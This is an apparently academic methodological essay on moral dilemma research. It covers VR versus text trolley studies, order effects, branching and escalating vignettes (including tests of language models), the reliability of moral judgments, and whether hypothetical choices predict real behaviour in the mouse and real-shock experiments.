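Studies of sacrificial dilemmas have found even larger differences. In Francis and colleagues' footbridge experiment, 70% of the headset group pushed the man, but only 20% of readers called pushing acceptable. When they repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, the figures were 63% and 10%.

They also tested whether the joystick itself encouraged people to push. Another 40 people answered text dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. The victims' shouting doesn't explain much either, since only one of the 14 people who pushed in the first experiment did so after the shouting began.

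But the task changed along with the medium, because the people wearing the headset had to act while the readers only answered questions. The wording also differed: the text said that the stranger would die and the five workmen would be saved, while the voice in the headset mentioned only saving people. In the repeat experiment, the headset group also scored higher on psychopathic traits, although these scores did not predict who pushed.

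Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) reviewed 29 papers in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* and concluded that people generally make more "utilitarian" choices in virtual reality than in text. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because only one of the six studies cited for the general trend compared virtual reality with text, according to the review's table. The other five compared conditions within virtual reality. In one of them, about 90% of participants sacrificed one person to save five in the switch case, much the same proportion as in earlier surveys.

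The exception is an experiment by Patil and colleagues, which used several versions of the trolley problem. The same 40 people made the "utilitarian" choice 95% of the time in the simulation and 76% of the time in text. But *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* notes that the participants saw the simulation on a desktop screen, so the difference can't be due to a headset.

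Other comparisons found smaller differences or none. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, 43% of the headset group pushed the man, while 31% of those who read the scenario endorsed the sacrifice. With 107 participants, this gap could be due to chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Headset participants were more likely than readers to explain their choice by the consequences for those involved. Some also blamed an error or an impulse, which no reader did. A push made by mistake doesn't reflect a moral judgment, but it still counts as a "utilitarian" choice in the results.

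Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, kept the task the same across media. Participants chose which of two obstacles a car should spare, both in a realistic street scene and in a version with text on a grey background. Some used a headset and others an ordinary monitor. Across conditions, people saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The medium made little difference overall, although in one of the two experiments people gave elderly victims more weight in the street scene than in the text version.

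These results suggest that much of the gap in the footbridge experiments comes from the difference between acting and judging. The evidence is indirect, because choosing which of two people to spare differs from deciding whether to kill someone who would otherwise be safe.

### Realism or vividness?

One explanation for the extra "utilitarian" choices is that people in a simulation can see the victims, which draws their attention to the outcome. The traffic clips don't fit this explanation, because the outcome mattered less on video. Perhaps people give more weight to whatever is most striking in the scene. This could be the five people on the track in the footbridge scenario and the mistreated child in the traffic clips.

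This idea fits both sets of results, but a direct test did not support it. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which making the deaths of the five easier to see and hear did not significantly change the share of people who sacrificed the one. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

A headset also doesn't make an implausible story believable. Critics cited in the review point out that participants on the virtual footbridge didn't know why they were there, and that a voice from outside the scene suggested pushing the man. In the simulation by Patil and colleagues, participants hovered above the tracks. These features reduce what the critics call context-realism (how plausible the situation is) and perspectival fidelity (how closely the view matches what a person really there would see).

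Immersion can still make people take a study more seriously. In the two footbridge experiments by Francis and colleagues, heart rates rose by five to six beats per minute among participants wearing the headset but barely changed among readers. But the second heart-rate reading came after participants had watched someone die, so it doesn't show how they felt while deciding. The change in heart rate did not predict who pushed.

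More realism also raises an ethical problem. Some critics argue that it is wrong to put someone through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. By this standard, a perfectly convincing simulation of the footbridge dilemma would be hard to justify, but a simulation of driving up to a yellow light usually would not be.

Domurat argues that researchers should ask whether the decision depends on something that immersion can supply (space, a body, emotion or other people) and worry less about realism and vividness in general. For example, anger is part of the decision to hit someone in a bar fight. In one study, people who watched a bar fight in a 360-degree video reported a stronger intention to be aggressive than people who read about it, and anger helped explain the difference.

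Whether the yellow-light story needs video depends on the research question. Video is useful for studying how bystanders judge a car that speeds up, because it can show speed and distance. But bystanders rarely know how the driver treats her child, so they would be unlikely to see the scene that seems to have influenced viewers most.

### Checks for a comparison between media

Before comparing verdicts, the researcher should run a manipulation check for each factor in each medium. One group reads the stories and another watches the clips. Both groups rate, on separate scales, how good a person the driver is, how serious the violation was and how bad the outcome was.

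Suppose readers rate the caring and abusive parents 3 points apart, and viewers rate them 6 points apart. The researcher can tone down the opening scene, or describe the mistreatment more fully in the text, until the gaps are similar. If character still affects verdicts more on video, a stronger manipulation is a less likely explanation. Asking about the violation would also show whether readers noticed that the driver had broken a rule, and whether they thought it mattered.

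A comparison between media also needs a text control group. The researcher should recruit people for the text and video groups at the same time, from the same population, and assign them at random. Both groups should get the same number of stories and the same question. To separate the effect of the medium from that of the task in the footbridge case, some headset users should only judge whether pushing is acceptable, and some readers should have to choose what to do within the same time limit as the headset users who act.

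Borrowing a control group from an earlier study is risky. In one experiment in *Simulating Moral Actions*, people used a device that let them feel themselves pushing the man, and the researchers compared them with the text and headset groups from the 2016 study. All three groups came from the public in and around Plymouth, but people recruited for different studies can still differ. Such differences can change a study's conclusions. If Cecchini and colleagues had used the 2025 philosophers as the text group in the traffic research, they would have concluded that following the rule raises ratings in both text and video.

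## Decisions that unfold over time

A respondent who reads about a parent at a yellow light judges a finished story once, but many real decisions unfold over time. The woman who promised to help a friend move house could get three calls from her father in one morning. At nine he has a cough, at ten he is feverish and dizzy, and at eleven he has chest pain. After each call she can keep carrying boxes or leave. The longer she stays, the less her friend has left to carry and the longer her father has been alone.

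In a *dynamic test*, the respondent answers while the story is still unfolding. A researcher can add time pressure, late information, earlier choices that change the later situation, or a chance to revise, each without the others. Driving simulators, for example, usually have time pressure, but one crash doesn't affect the next.

### Fixed and branching stories

In a fixed sequence, every respondent reads about the same three calls. This makes answers easy to compare, but the story can contradict a respondent's answer. Someone who says the woman should go to her father at nine will then read that she is still carrying boxes at ten. Asking respondents to rate her decisions instead of deciding for her avoids this problem.

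In a branching sequence, each answer determines the next scene. If a respondent has a character leave at nine, she is with her father when he becomes dizzy and has to decide whether to call a doctor. Respondents face the consequences of their choices, but after two or three steps they may be answering completely different questions from one another.

The researcher also has to decide whether anything carries over from one step to the next. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put 189 people through a series of virtual crashes in random order, and nothing carried over from one crash to the next. This design works well for testing whether drivers consider the victims' ages, but it can't show whether someone who has just run a person over to save others finds it easier to do so again, because the random order spreads any such effect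 evenly over all the crashes.

### The same verdict by different paths

Suppose respondents rate from 1 to 10 how acceptable it would be for the woman to leave after each call. Ana and Ben both end with a 9:

| Respondent | Cough | Dizziness | Chest pain | Net change | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The net change is the last rating minus the first. Ana's is 7, so she thinks the promise should be kept until the danger to the father is serious. Ben's is 0. He may think family always comes first, or that promises about moving house matter little. Ana and Ben would have looked identical if they had rated only a single vignette about chest pain.

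Ben has the same net change as someone who answers 9, 3 and 9, so the table includes total movement, which adds up the size of every change regardless of direction. Ben's total is 0, while the other respondent's is 6 + 6 = 12. Subtracting the size of the net change from the total gives a score for backtracking, which is 0 for Ana and Ben and 12 for the other respondent.

Unreliable ratings inflate total movement. Suppose a respondent's opinion never changes, but each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √2 × 0.80 ≈ 1.13 points. Over two changes, this respondent will appear to move by about 2.3 points, so small differences in total movement mean very little.

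Adding up the ratings of the woman's individual decisions may not show how respondents would judge her whole morning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had ten language models compare people, each described by two acts. The summed scores of the separate acts explained 73% of the variance in how the models ranked these people. But all ten models ranked people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, even when the sums were nearly equal. The average advantage was small, at 35 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. The two acts had no order in time, so a sequence of decisions could produce further effects.

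### Philosophers are not immune to order effects

Answering a question about one story can change a person's answer about the next, even if the second story stays the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that these *order effects* were about as large in professional philosophers as in other people.

They then tried to eliminate the effects. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases in random order. One was the switch case, and the other was either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops someone through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

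| Case | Average when rated first | Average when rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |

People rated the switch a full point worse if they had just judged one of the other cases, while their ratings of the footbridge barely changed. People who have just condemned the push may feel they have to be consistent about the switch. When the switch came first, 24% gave it and the footbridge the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

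Philosophical training made no detectable difference. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same was 26% when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it was 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but they do seem to have been affected by the order of the cases.

Thinking longer didn't reduce the order effects either. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest but showed order effects just as large. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' verdicts.

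The evidence that order also changes people's principles is much weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch first later agreed that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge first. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

Randomising the order does not remove the problem, because the average then mixes first and second answers. For the switch, that average is about 3.7, which is not how people rate the case on its own. The gap between the footbridge and the switch is about 2.3 points in first answers but only about 1.0 in second answers. A researcher who wants each case judged on its own should compare only first answers, which means discarding half the data.

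### Did they change their minds?

An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. The footbridge case may remind someone that the worker on the side track also has a right not to be killed, which is a good reason to reconsider flipping the switch.

Letting everyone revise their first rating after reading both cases would help to separate learning from mere influence. If the footbridge case taught people something about the switch, those who rated the switch first should move from 3.2 towards 4.2. If the two groups remain a point apart despite having read the same cases, the order is still affecting their verdicts. People may refuse to revise because they dislike admitting a mistake, so it would help to hide their earlier ratings.

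The three phone calls need a different check, because the chest pain always comes last. Ratings could rise because of the father's condition or because repeating the question makes people doubt their earlier answer. To separate these effects, a control group can hear from the father just as often but learn nothing new. Suppose the average rating rises from 4.0 to 7.0 with the bad news and from 4.0 to 4.8 without it. The news then accounts for 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 points.

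Another check is to vary the order of two pieces of information. Half of the respondents first learn that the father has chest pain and then that the friend has found another helper. The other half learn the same facts in reverse order. Both groups end up with the same information, so any difference between their final ratings is an order effect. A third group can hear everything at once and give only a final rating, which would show whether committing to an early verdict makes people slow to change it.

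### One second to choose a lane

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, 105 people drove a virtual car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to hit. The obstacles were objects, animals or people, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

When participants had four seconds to choose, a simple model that gave each obstacle a single value correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 80.8% when they had one second. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes moral decisions less consistent. But some of the inconsistency could come from people pressing the wrong key in a hurry. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in 2.8% of the slow trials and 12.0% of the fast ones, which hardly anyone would do on purpose.

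Slips like these could explain most of the drop. Let e be the probability that a slip reverses the intended choice, and let a be the share of intended choices that the model predicts correctly. The share of recorded choices it gets right is then:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

For the slow trials, 0.916 = 0.028 + 0.944a, so a = 0.941. If people had the same priorities in the fast trials, the model would get 83.5% right (0.12 + 0.76 × 0.941 = 0.835). Slips would therefore account for about 8 of the 11 points. The slip rates are rough because only about 100 trials in each condition had an empty lane, and a true slip rate of 15% in the fast trials would explain the whole drop. The experiment shows that hurried drivers choose less consistently, but not that their moral priorities change.

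Studies differ on what people do when they must choose between hitting one person and hitting several. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found that drivers in virtual reality mostly behaved as a utilitarian would. But *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* cites a study in which people had about two seconds to choose, and only 43% made the utilitarian choice while the other 57% did nothing.

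The shortage of time can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues, people had 2.5 seconds to steer a trolley and saved the larger group 96% of the time. They had to steer one way or the other because a stationary trolley blocked the track ahead. When doing nothing is possible, researchers can't tell whether someone who does nothing objects to intervening or hasn't taken in the scene in time.

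Hurried people don't always freeze, though. In the lane experiment, participants had a slight tendency to stay in their lane when they had four seconds to respond, but not when they had one. A simulator study should therefore include trials in which one lane is empty, to estimate the slip rate, and ask participants after each crash whether they hit what they meant to hit.

Text studies can use longer time limits. In one study by Suter and Hertwig, some people had to answer within eight seconds, while others had to think for three minutes. The hurried group gave fewer "utilitarian" answers to difficult cases such as the footbridge. This fits Greene's theory, although the evidence on quick answers is mixed.

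### Language models in escalating dilemmas

The text a language model works from can include earlier scenes and its own earlier answers. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 3,302 five-step dilemmas in *The Staircase of Ethics*. Each dilemma starts with a fairly ordinary conflict and escalates, in some cases to a choice about torture. At every step, the model must choose between two actions.

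GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas. Three language models then labelled each action with the value it mainly served: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty or sanctity (roughly, purity). A model's preference score for a value is the share of times it chose the action with that label, minus 0.5. The score therefore runs from −0.5 (never) to +0.5 (always). Wu and colleagues highlight these shifts:

| Model | Value | Starting score | Final score |
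|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | fairness | +0.026 | +0.182 |
| GPT-4o | liberty | −0.232 | −0.164 |
| GLM-4-Air | loyalty | −0.232 | −0.314 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | sanctity | +0.020 | −0.083 |

Gemini went from choosing the fairness option about 53% of the time to about 68%. Scores for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in all nine models. Wu and colleagues say that every model kept the direction of its preferences, but Claude's score for sanctity went from slightly positive to negative.

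These shifts don't show that the models changed their priorities. The dilemmas at step five are different from the ones at step one, so Gemini may have chosen fairness more often because the fairness options were better. Testing whether the history matters requires presenting the same fifth step with and without the first four. Wu and colleagues compared these formats and report that models without the history made more care-centred choices and were less coherent across steps. This is better evidence that history matters than the shifts in the table, but a description of the difference isn't enough. We would also need to know how much each preference score at step five changes when the history is removed.

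The fixed sequence also limits what the test can show about consequences. In Wu and colleagues' example, a person finds a wallet and must decide whether to return it. A stranger then claims it and later threatens the finder with a knife. These later events make no sense if the finder has already returned the wallet to its owner.

They also conclude that the models have no stable moral principles, partly because their preferences seem circular. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time, and care over fairness 52% of the time. But these figures give a consistent order of care, sanctity, then fairness, and the other two models they give as examples have the same order. Each comparison also uses a different set of dilemmas, so even a circular result could come from differences between the dilemmas instead of the model's values.

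Wu and colleagues ranked the nine models by their preference for authority at each step and found that the order depended on the step. The rankings at steps one and two were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between steps four and five was only 0.37. A single-step test could therefore poorly predict which model will defer most to authority in a longer conversation.

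### A bad story before the question

Earlier text can also influence a model even when it is unrelated to the question. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a standard set of moral questions before and after giving them grim stories to read. Of the 300 stories, 100 came from real murder cases, and the rest described everyday wrongs such as lying and violations of privacy. The test has only one step, from the stories to the questions, and the models make no choices in the stories.

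GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% after the model was given first-person accounts of extreme violence. Mistral-7B's fell from 53% to 39%, and Llama-3.3-Nemotron's hardly changed. Yu and colleagues report average drops of 12% to 31%, which seem to be relative to the starting accuracy. By that measure, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 18% and Mistral-7B's by about 27%.

They attribute the drop to the stories' moral content, but a long text of any kind might distract a model from the questions. The before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include a control, such as an equally long text about a neutral subject like gardening.

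Two other results do suggest that content matters. First-person stories damaged answers more than third-person versions of the same events did, though the two should be about equally distracting. Stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people damaged answers about vulnerable people more than murder stories did. It remains unclear how much of the effect is due to content.

Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the change. Some models became more lenient after reading the stories, while others started to condemn harmless behaviour, and both changes lower the score. A researcher should count the two kinds of error separately, because a counselling chatbot that excuses cruelty needs a different fix from one that finds fault with everything. Graded answers could also show a model becoming more lenient before its verdicts flip.

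All the models in these two studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the sizes of the shifts may be out of date. Tests of any model still need a no-history condition and a neutral text.

### What branching costs

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, was an early attempt to test language models in branching stories. It uses 134 text-based adventure games in which an agent's choices lead to different scenes, and it counts the agent's harmful, deceptive and power-seeking acts. The escalating dilemmas in *The Staircase of Ethics* are newer and easier to compare across models, but the next scene is the same whatever the model chooses.

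Each added decision in a branching story requires many more scenes and leaves fewer respondents in each. A story with five yes/no decisions needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 scenes if no two branches meet. If 300 respondents split evenly every time, about 19 people reach each of the last 16 scenes, but real splits are rarely even. If 80% choose the more popular option at each step, about 123 people reach the most popular final scene (300 × 0.8⁴), and on average fewer than one reaches the least popular (300 × 0.2⁴). Adding a compromise option at every step would raise the number of scenes from 31 to 121.

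The other problem is that people choose their own branches, and adding respondents would not solve it. Suppose those who told the woman to leave at nine are later more willing to call an ambulance. Seeing the father up close may have influenced them, or they may have been more worried about him from the start.

With a language model, the researcher can avoid this problem by writing an earlier choice into the record and running the next scene again with the opposite choice. With people, the closest equivalent is to assign the woman's first decision at random and let respondents make the later ones. Random assignment separates the effect of the situation from the effect of who ends up in it, but respondents may feel less bound by a decision they didn't make.

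Letting the branches rejoin reduces the number of scenes needed. Whatever respondents choose at nine and ten, the woman is at her father's flat by eleven and has to decide whether to call an ambulance, so everyone answers the same final question. If the branches rejoin after every second decision, five yes/no decisions need only seven scenes (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1). The researcher has to make sure that the earlier choices still matter in the shared scene, for example by having the friend ring up, either grateful or furious.

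## Checking scores against repeated answers and real behaviour

After scoring a test, a researcher can check, in order, whether people give similar answers when they retake it, whether their scores agree with related measures, and whether the scores predict what people do. The order matters because scores that change randomly from week to week can't agree closely with another measure or predict much behaviour, however good the scenarios are.

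### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which patient should receive a kidney when only one was available. The participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Answers were less stable when people found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

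Most surveys ask each question once, so they can't show how often a respondent's answers change. Suppose a respondent prefers patient A but gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. Her answers on two different days will agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76, so they will conflict about a quarter of the time even though her preference never changed.

Inconsistent answers are a problem for software that learns from stated preferences, such as a program meant to allocate kidneys the way the public would. Even a program that predicted the respondent's true preference perfectly would match only 86% of her recorded answers, and one that matched more would be reproducing some of her slips. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 14% to about 5% if the slips are independent, which they may not be. She may also change an answer because she has reconsidered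 the case and formed a new preference, and the majority rule would treat that change as noise.

Unstable answers may also show that a decision was close, which a single forced choice can't reveal. Ratings of 5 and 6 for the two patients' claims show this in one session. The ratings will also vary from day to day, but a change from 6 to 5 distorts the data less than a switch from one patient to the other.

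Averaging over many answers also makes scores more reliable, which is why the CNI model's C and N scores were much more stable over a month than its I score.

### How unreliability caps a correlation

Random error makes two measures look less related than they are. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour)

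Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that does not come from random error. A retest correlation is one way to estimate it. The table shows how unreliability affects the observed correlation between a moral score and some behaviour when the true correlation is 0.50. The last column gives the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the observed correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

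| Reliability of the score | Reliability of the behaviour | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 122 |
| 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 253 |

With the reliabilities in the last row, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.35.

The measure of behaviour is often less reliable than the test score. A test can include dozens of questions, but an experiment with real stakes may observe each person only once, and a single act can depend on tiredness, a misunderstanding or who else is in the room. Recording behaviour as yes or no lowers the correlation further, just as yes/no answers do. If 84% of people act one way and 16% the other, the correlation is about two thirds of what it would be if the researcher could measure how inclined each person was to act.

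### Agreement with related measures

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made the second and third checks on the same people. They first gave 208 students at Ghent University ten written sacrificial dilemmas. The students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it was to make the sacrifice and, separately, how appropriate it was to refuse.

Students who approved more of the sacrifices tended to score higher on psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.24) and on enjoyment of hard thinking (0.23), and slightly lower on concern for others (−0.14). Earlier studies had found the same pattern, so the ratings seem to measure the same thing as other dilemma tests. This is fairly weak support for the test, because all these scores come from one questionnaire, and someone who likes to appear tough can answer that way throughout.

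The two ratings of each dilemma are more informative, because they can show whether approval of one option is independent of approval of the other. A forced choice can't show this, since accepting the sacrifice means rejecting the refusal. In the ratings, the correlation between approving of the sacrifice and approving of the refusal was only −0.12. Unreliability can't explain the weak correlation, because the ten ratings of each kind had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.81, and correcting for them changes it only to −0.14. Some of the students must have found both options defensible, or neither. The students' average ratings were 2.99 for the sacrifice and 2.47 for the refusal, which suggests that neither seemed clearly right. Some of the independence may come from students who gave high ratings to everything.

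### One mouse or five

One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock.

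In the study, 208 students completed the questionnaire. Of these, 15 did not come to the laboratory and one withdrew on seeing the set-up, which left 192 to make the real decision about the mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do, making 275 decisions in all. Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* mistakenly gives 192 as the number who completed the questionnaire.

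Among students who faced real mice, 16% let the five be shocked, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the choice. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the raw percentages, is about 7 to 29 points. Students were therefore more willing to sacrifice the one mouse when the choice was real than when it was described in writing.

A hypothetical test can misjudge how people behave on average and still rank them correctly. If everyone is somewhat more willing to press a real button than an imaginary one, the people who approve most of sacrifices on paper could still be the most likely to press it. Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether approval in the ten earlier dilemmas predicted choices in the mouse dilemma. In the written version, each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of choosing to shock the one mouse by 2.14. In the real version, it multiplied them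 by 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1 (no effect). Psychopathic traits, empathy and the other personality measures did not predict the real choice either.

The earlier ratings predicted how people experienced the decision, though they didn't clearly predict the choice itself. Among those who pressed the button, each extra point of approval went with pressing it about 1.4 seconds sooner. Across all the students, it went with less doubt (0.6 points on a seven-point scale) and less discomfort (0.7 points).

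The students may not have believed the mice were in danger. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shocks would come. Only 12 were completely sure, and most had felt very uncomfortable, with an average rating of 5.34 out of 7. The results did not change when the researchers excluded the sceptics. Still, the average student thought the odds of a shock were roughly even, rather than seeing it as certain.

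### Did the dilemmas really fail to predict the choice?

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one significant and one non-significant result don't show that two associations differ. They combined the two groups, tested the difference directly, and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). The published figures also imply that the 95% confidence interval for the real-life odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes 1, which would mean no association, as well as the odds ratio of 2.14 from the written version.

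Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, agreed that this test had too little power to settle the matter, but maintained that the real-life group alone was large enough, with at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the written version. Their own results suggest that an association of that strength would have reached significance only about 56% of the time. The written version's odds ratio of 2.14 is 0.76 on the logarithmic scale that such models use, and the real-life estimate had a standard error of about 0.36 (ln 1.35 divided by its z-value of 0.83).

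The original article also reported a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favour of no association, meaning the data were 5.6 times as likely if the dilemma ratings were unrelated to the real choice as they were under the alternative hypothesis. But the alternative gave a probability of about 40% to enormous effects, which multiply or divide the odds by ten or more for each point of approval, so a modest effect could also have produced a Bayes factor favouring no association. If the effects assumed under the alternative had been a fifth as large on the logarithmic scale, the Bayes factor would have been only about 1.5.

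The groups also differed in timing. One group answered the written mouse dilemma straight after the ten others, when students could easily remember their answers and may have wanted to be consistent. The other group faced the real dilemma a week or two later, so the delay alone could have weakened the link with their earlier answers. A better comparison would assign students to the groups at random and bring both groups back after the same interval. In this study, the written version went to the students who were left over.

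In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted each student's approval of refusing from their approval of the sacrifice. This relative score predicted the real choice with marginal significance. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. They added that their analysis had already included both ratings.

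That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to use the difference to measure moral outlook. But the difference is a natural measure for predicting a choice between two options, and a single test of it can detect a pattern that separate tests of the two ratings miss. Because the link appears or disappears depending on how researchers combine the ratings, it is probably weak, but the study doesn't show that it is absent.

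Plunkett and Greene's broader objection was that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal processes within people, such as why the same person accepts flipping the switch but rejects pushing someone, not to sort people into types. This defends much of the research on dilemmas, but not the use of a person's or a language model's answers to predict how that person or model will behave.

### Mice, meals and other harms

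In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected to generalising from mice to humans, and from electric shocks to other kinds of harm. In an experiment they had published in 2014, the victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage, and participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five.

| Participants | Said they would click | Clicked when the meals were real |
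|---|---|---|
| British | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese | 73% | 49% |

Real stakes made people less willing to sacrifice one for five, the opposite of their effect in the mouse study. A researcher therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by adding a fixed number of points.

Bostyn and Roets replied that the orphanage decision differed from the one in their mouse study. The children were on another continent, and the effects came weeks later. The experiment also gave the orphanage more meals than it would otherwise have had, whatever participants chose, so participants were taking away a benefit rather than inflicting pain on an animal in front of them. This may explain why the results differ. But if the gap between what people say and what they do depends on the kind of harm, we can learn little about layoffs or scarce medicine from a study of painful shocks to mice.

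Colman and colleagues also objected that the mouse study asked students whether a sacrifice was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but never asked whether pressing the button was appropriate in the case of the mice. A student could think it right to press the button and still be unable to do it. In a later experiment with the Ugandan meals, Colman and colleagues asked for both judgments and actions. More people judged it permissible to click a switch than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, but the researchers did not detect a difference in how often people did each. Judgments of rightness were still related to what people did.

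They also doubted that the deception had worked, because the students would probably know about the Milgram experiments, in which people believed they were giving a stranger painful shocks. Bostyn and Roets replied that suspicion depends on how believable the set-up is, not on whether the shocks later turn out to be fake. That is correct, but an average suspicion of 55% suggests that the set-up was only moderately believable.

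### Real shocks to people

The Ghent researchers then replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reported on 438 participants. A later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2025, added a second study that brought the total to 794.

Participants first answered written dilemmas. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead. The three were confederates, but the pain was real, so participants' suspicion was less of a problem than with the mice.

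This time the written answers did predict behaviour, but how strongly is less clear. The abstract of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* says that the answers "moderately" predicted what people did, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Neither gives a number. Either way, the result is evidence against the strongest reading of the mouse study, that hypothetical answers don't predict real choices at all. It fits the weaker reading that Evans and Brandt had left open, that the link was real but too small to detect reliably with 192 students.

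The experiment also varied two factors that should affect choices if written dilemmas are a good guide to behaviour. One was whether participants had to walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder or could act from a distance. Distance had no significant effect on their choices, although a similar contrast makes a large difference in the written switch and footbridge cases. The second study varied the gender of the people at risk, which also had no significant effect.

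After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched. Bostyn writes that knowing a person's first decision told the researchers nothing about the second, which may seem odd when two thirds of people repeated themselves. But if about 77% choose the sacrifice each time, and the two choices are unrelated, 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% will make the same choice twice by chance. (The 77% is only an illustration, not a result from the study.)

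The retest correlation was near zero partly because the situation had changed, whereas in a questionnaire such a low correlation would normally mean that the measure is useless. Many of those who switched said they wanted to share out the pain so that the same people didn't suffer twice. They were applying a consistent principle of fairness that required a different answer the second time, so it would be a mistake to treat their switches as random error in the formula above.

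The participants gave several other reasons that don't fit the usual two labels. Some thought the pair could bear the shock more easily because they had each other. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate and avoid responsibility for choosing a victim. A participant who spared the lone person out of sympathy for their isolation would count as a deontologist under the standard scoring, even though that reason doesn't involve a rule against harm. Researchers could vary isolation and past suffering in graded scenarios and estimate how much each one affects judgments.

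### Cash on the tracks

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them 15 new ones in which the trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Each track held 0, 1, 3 or 5 bonuses. Participants knew that one scenario would be drawn at random and that someone's choice in it would count.

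This design grades the situation but keeps the answer binary, which allows distinctions that a single dilemma can't make. Leaving the lever alone when five bonuses are on the main track and one is on the side track could reflect a rule against causing harm. That rule can't explain leaving it alone when the side track is empty, since pulling it would hurt nobody. Pulling the lever to destroy five bonuses instead of one looks more like spite or a misreading than an application of either moral theory.

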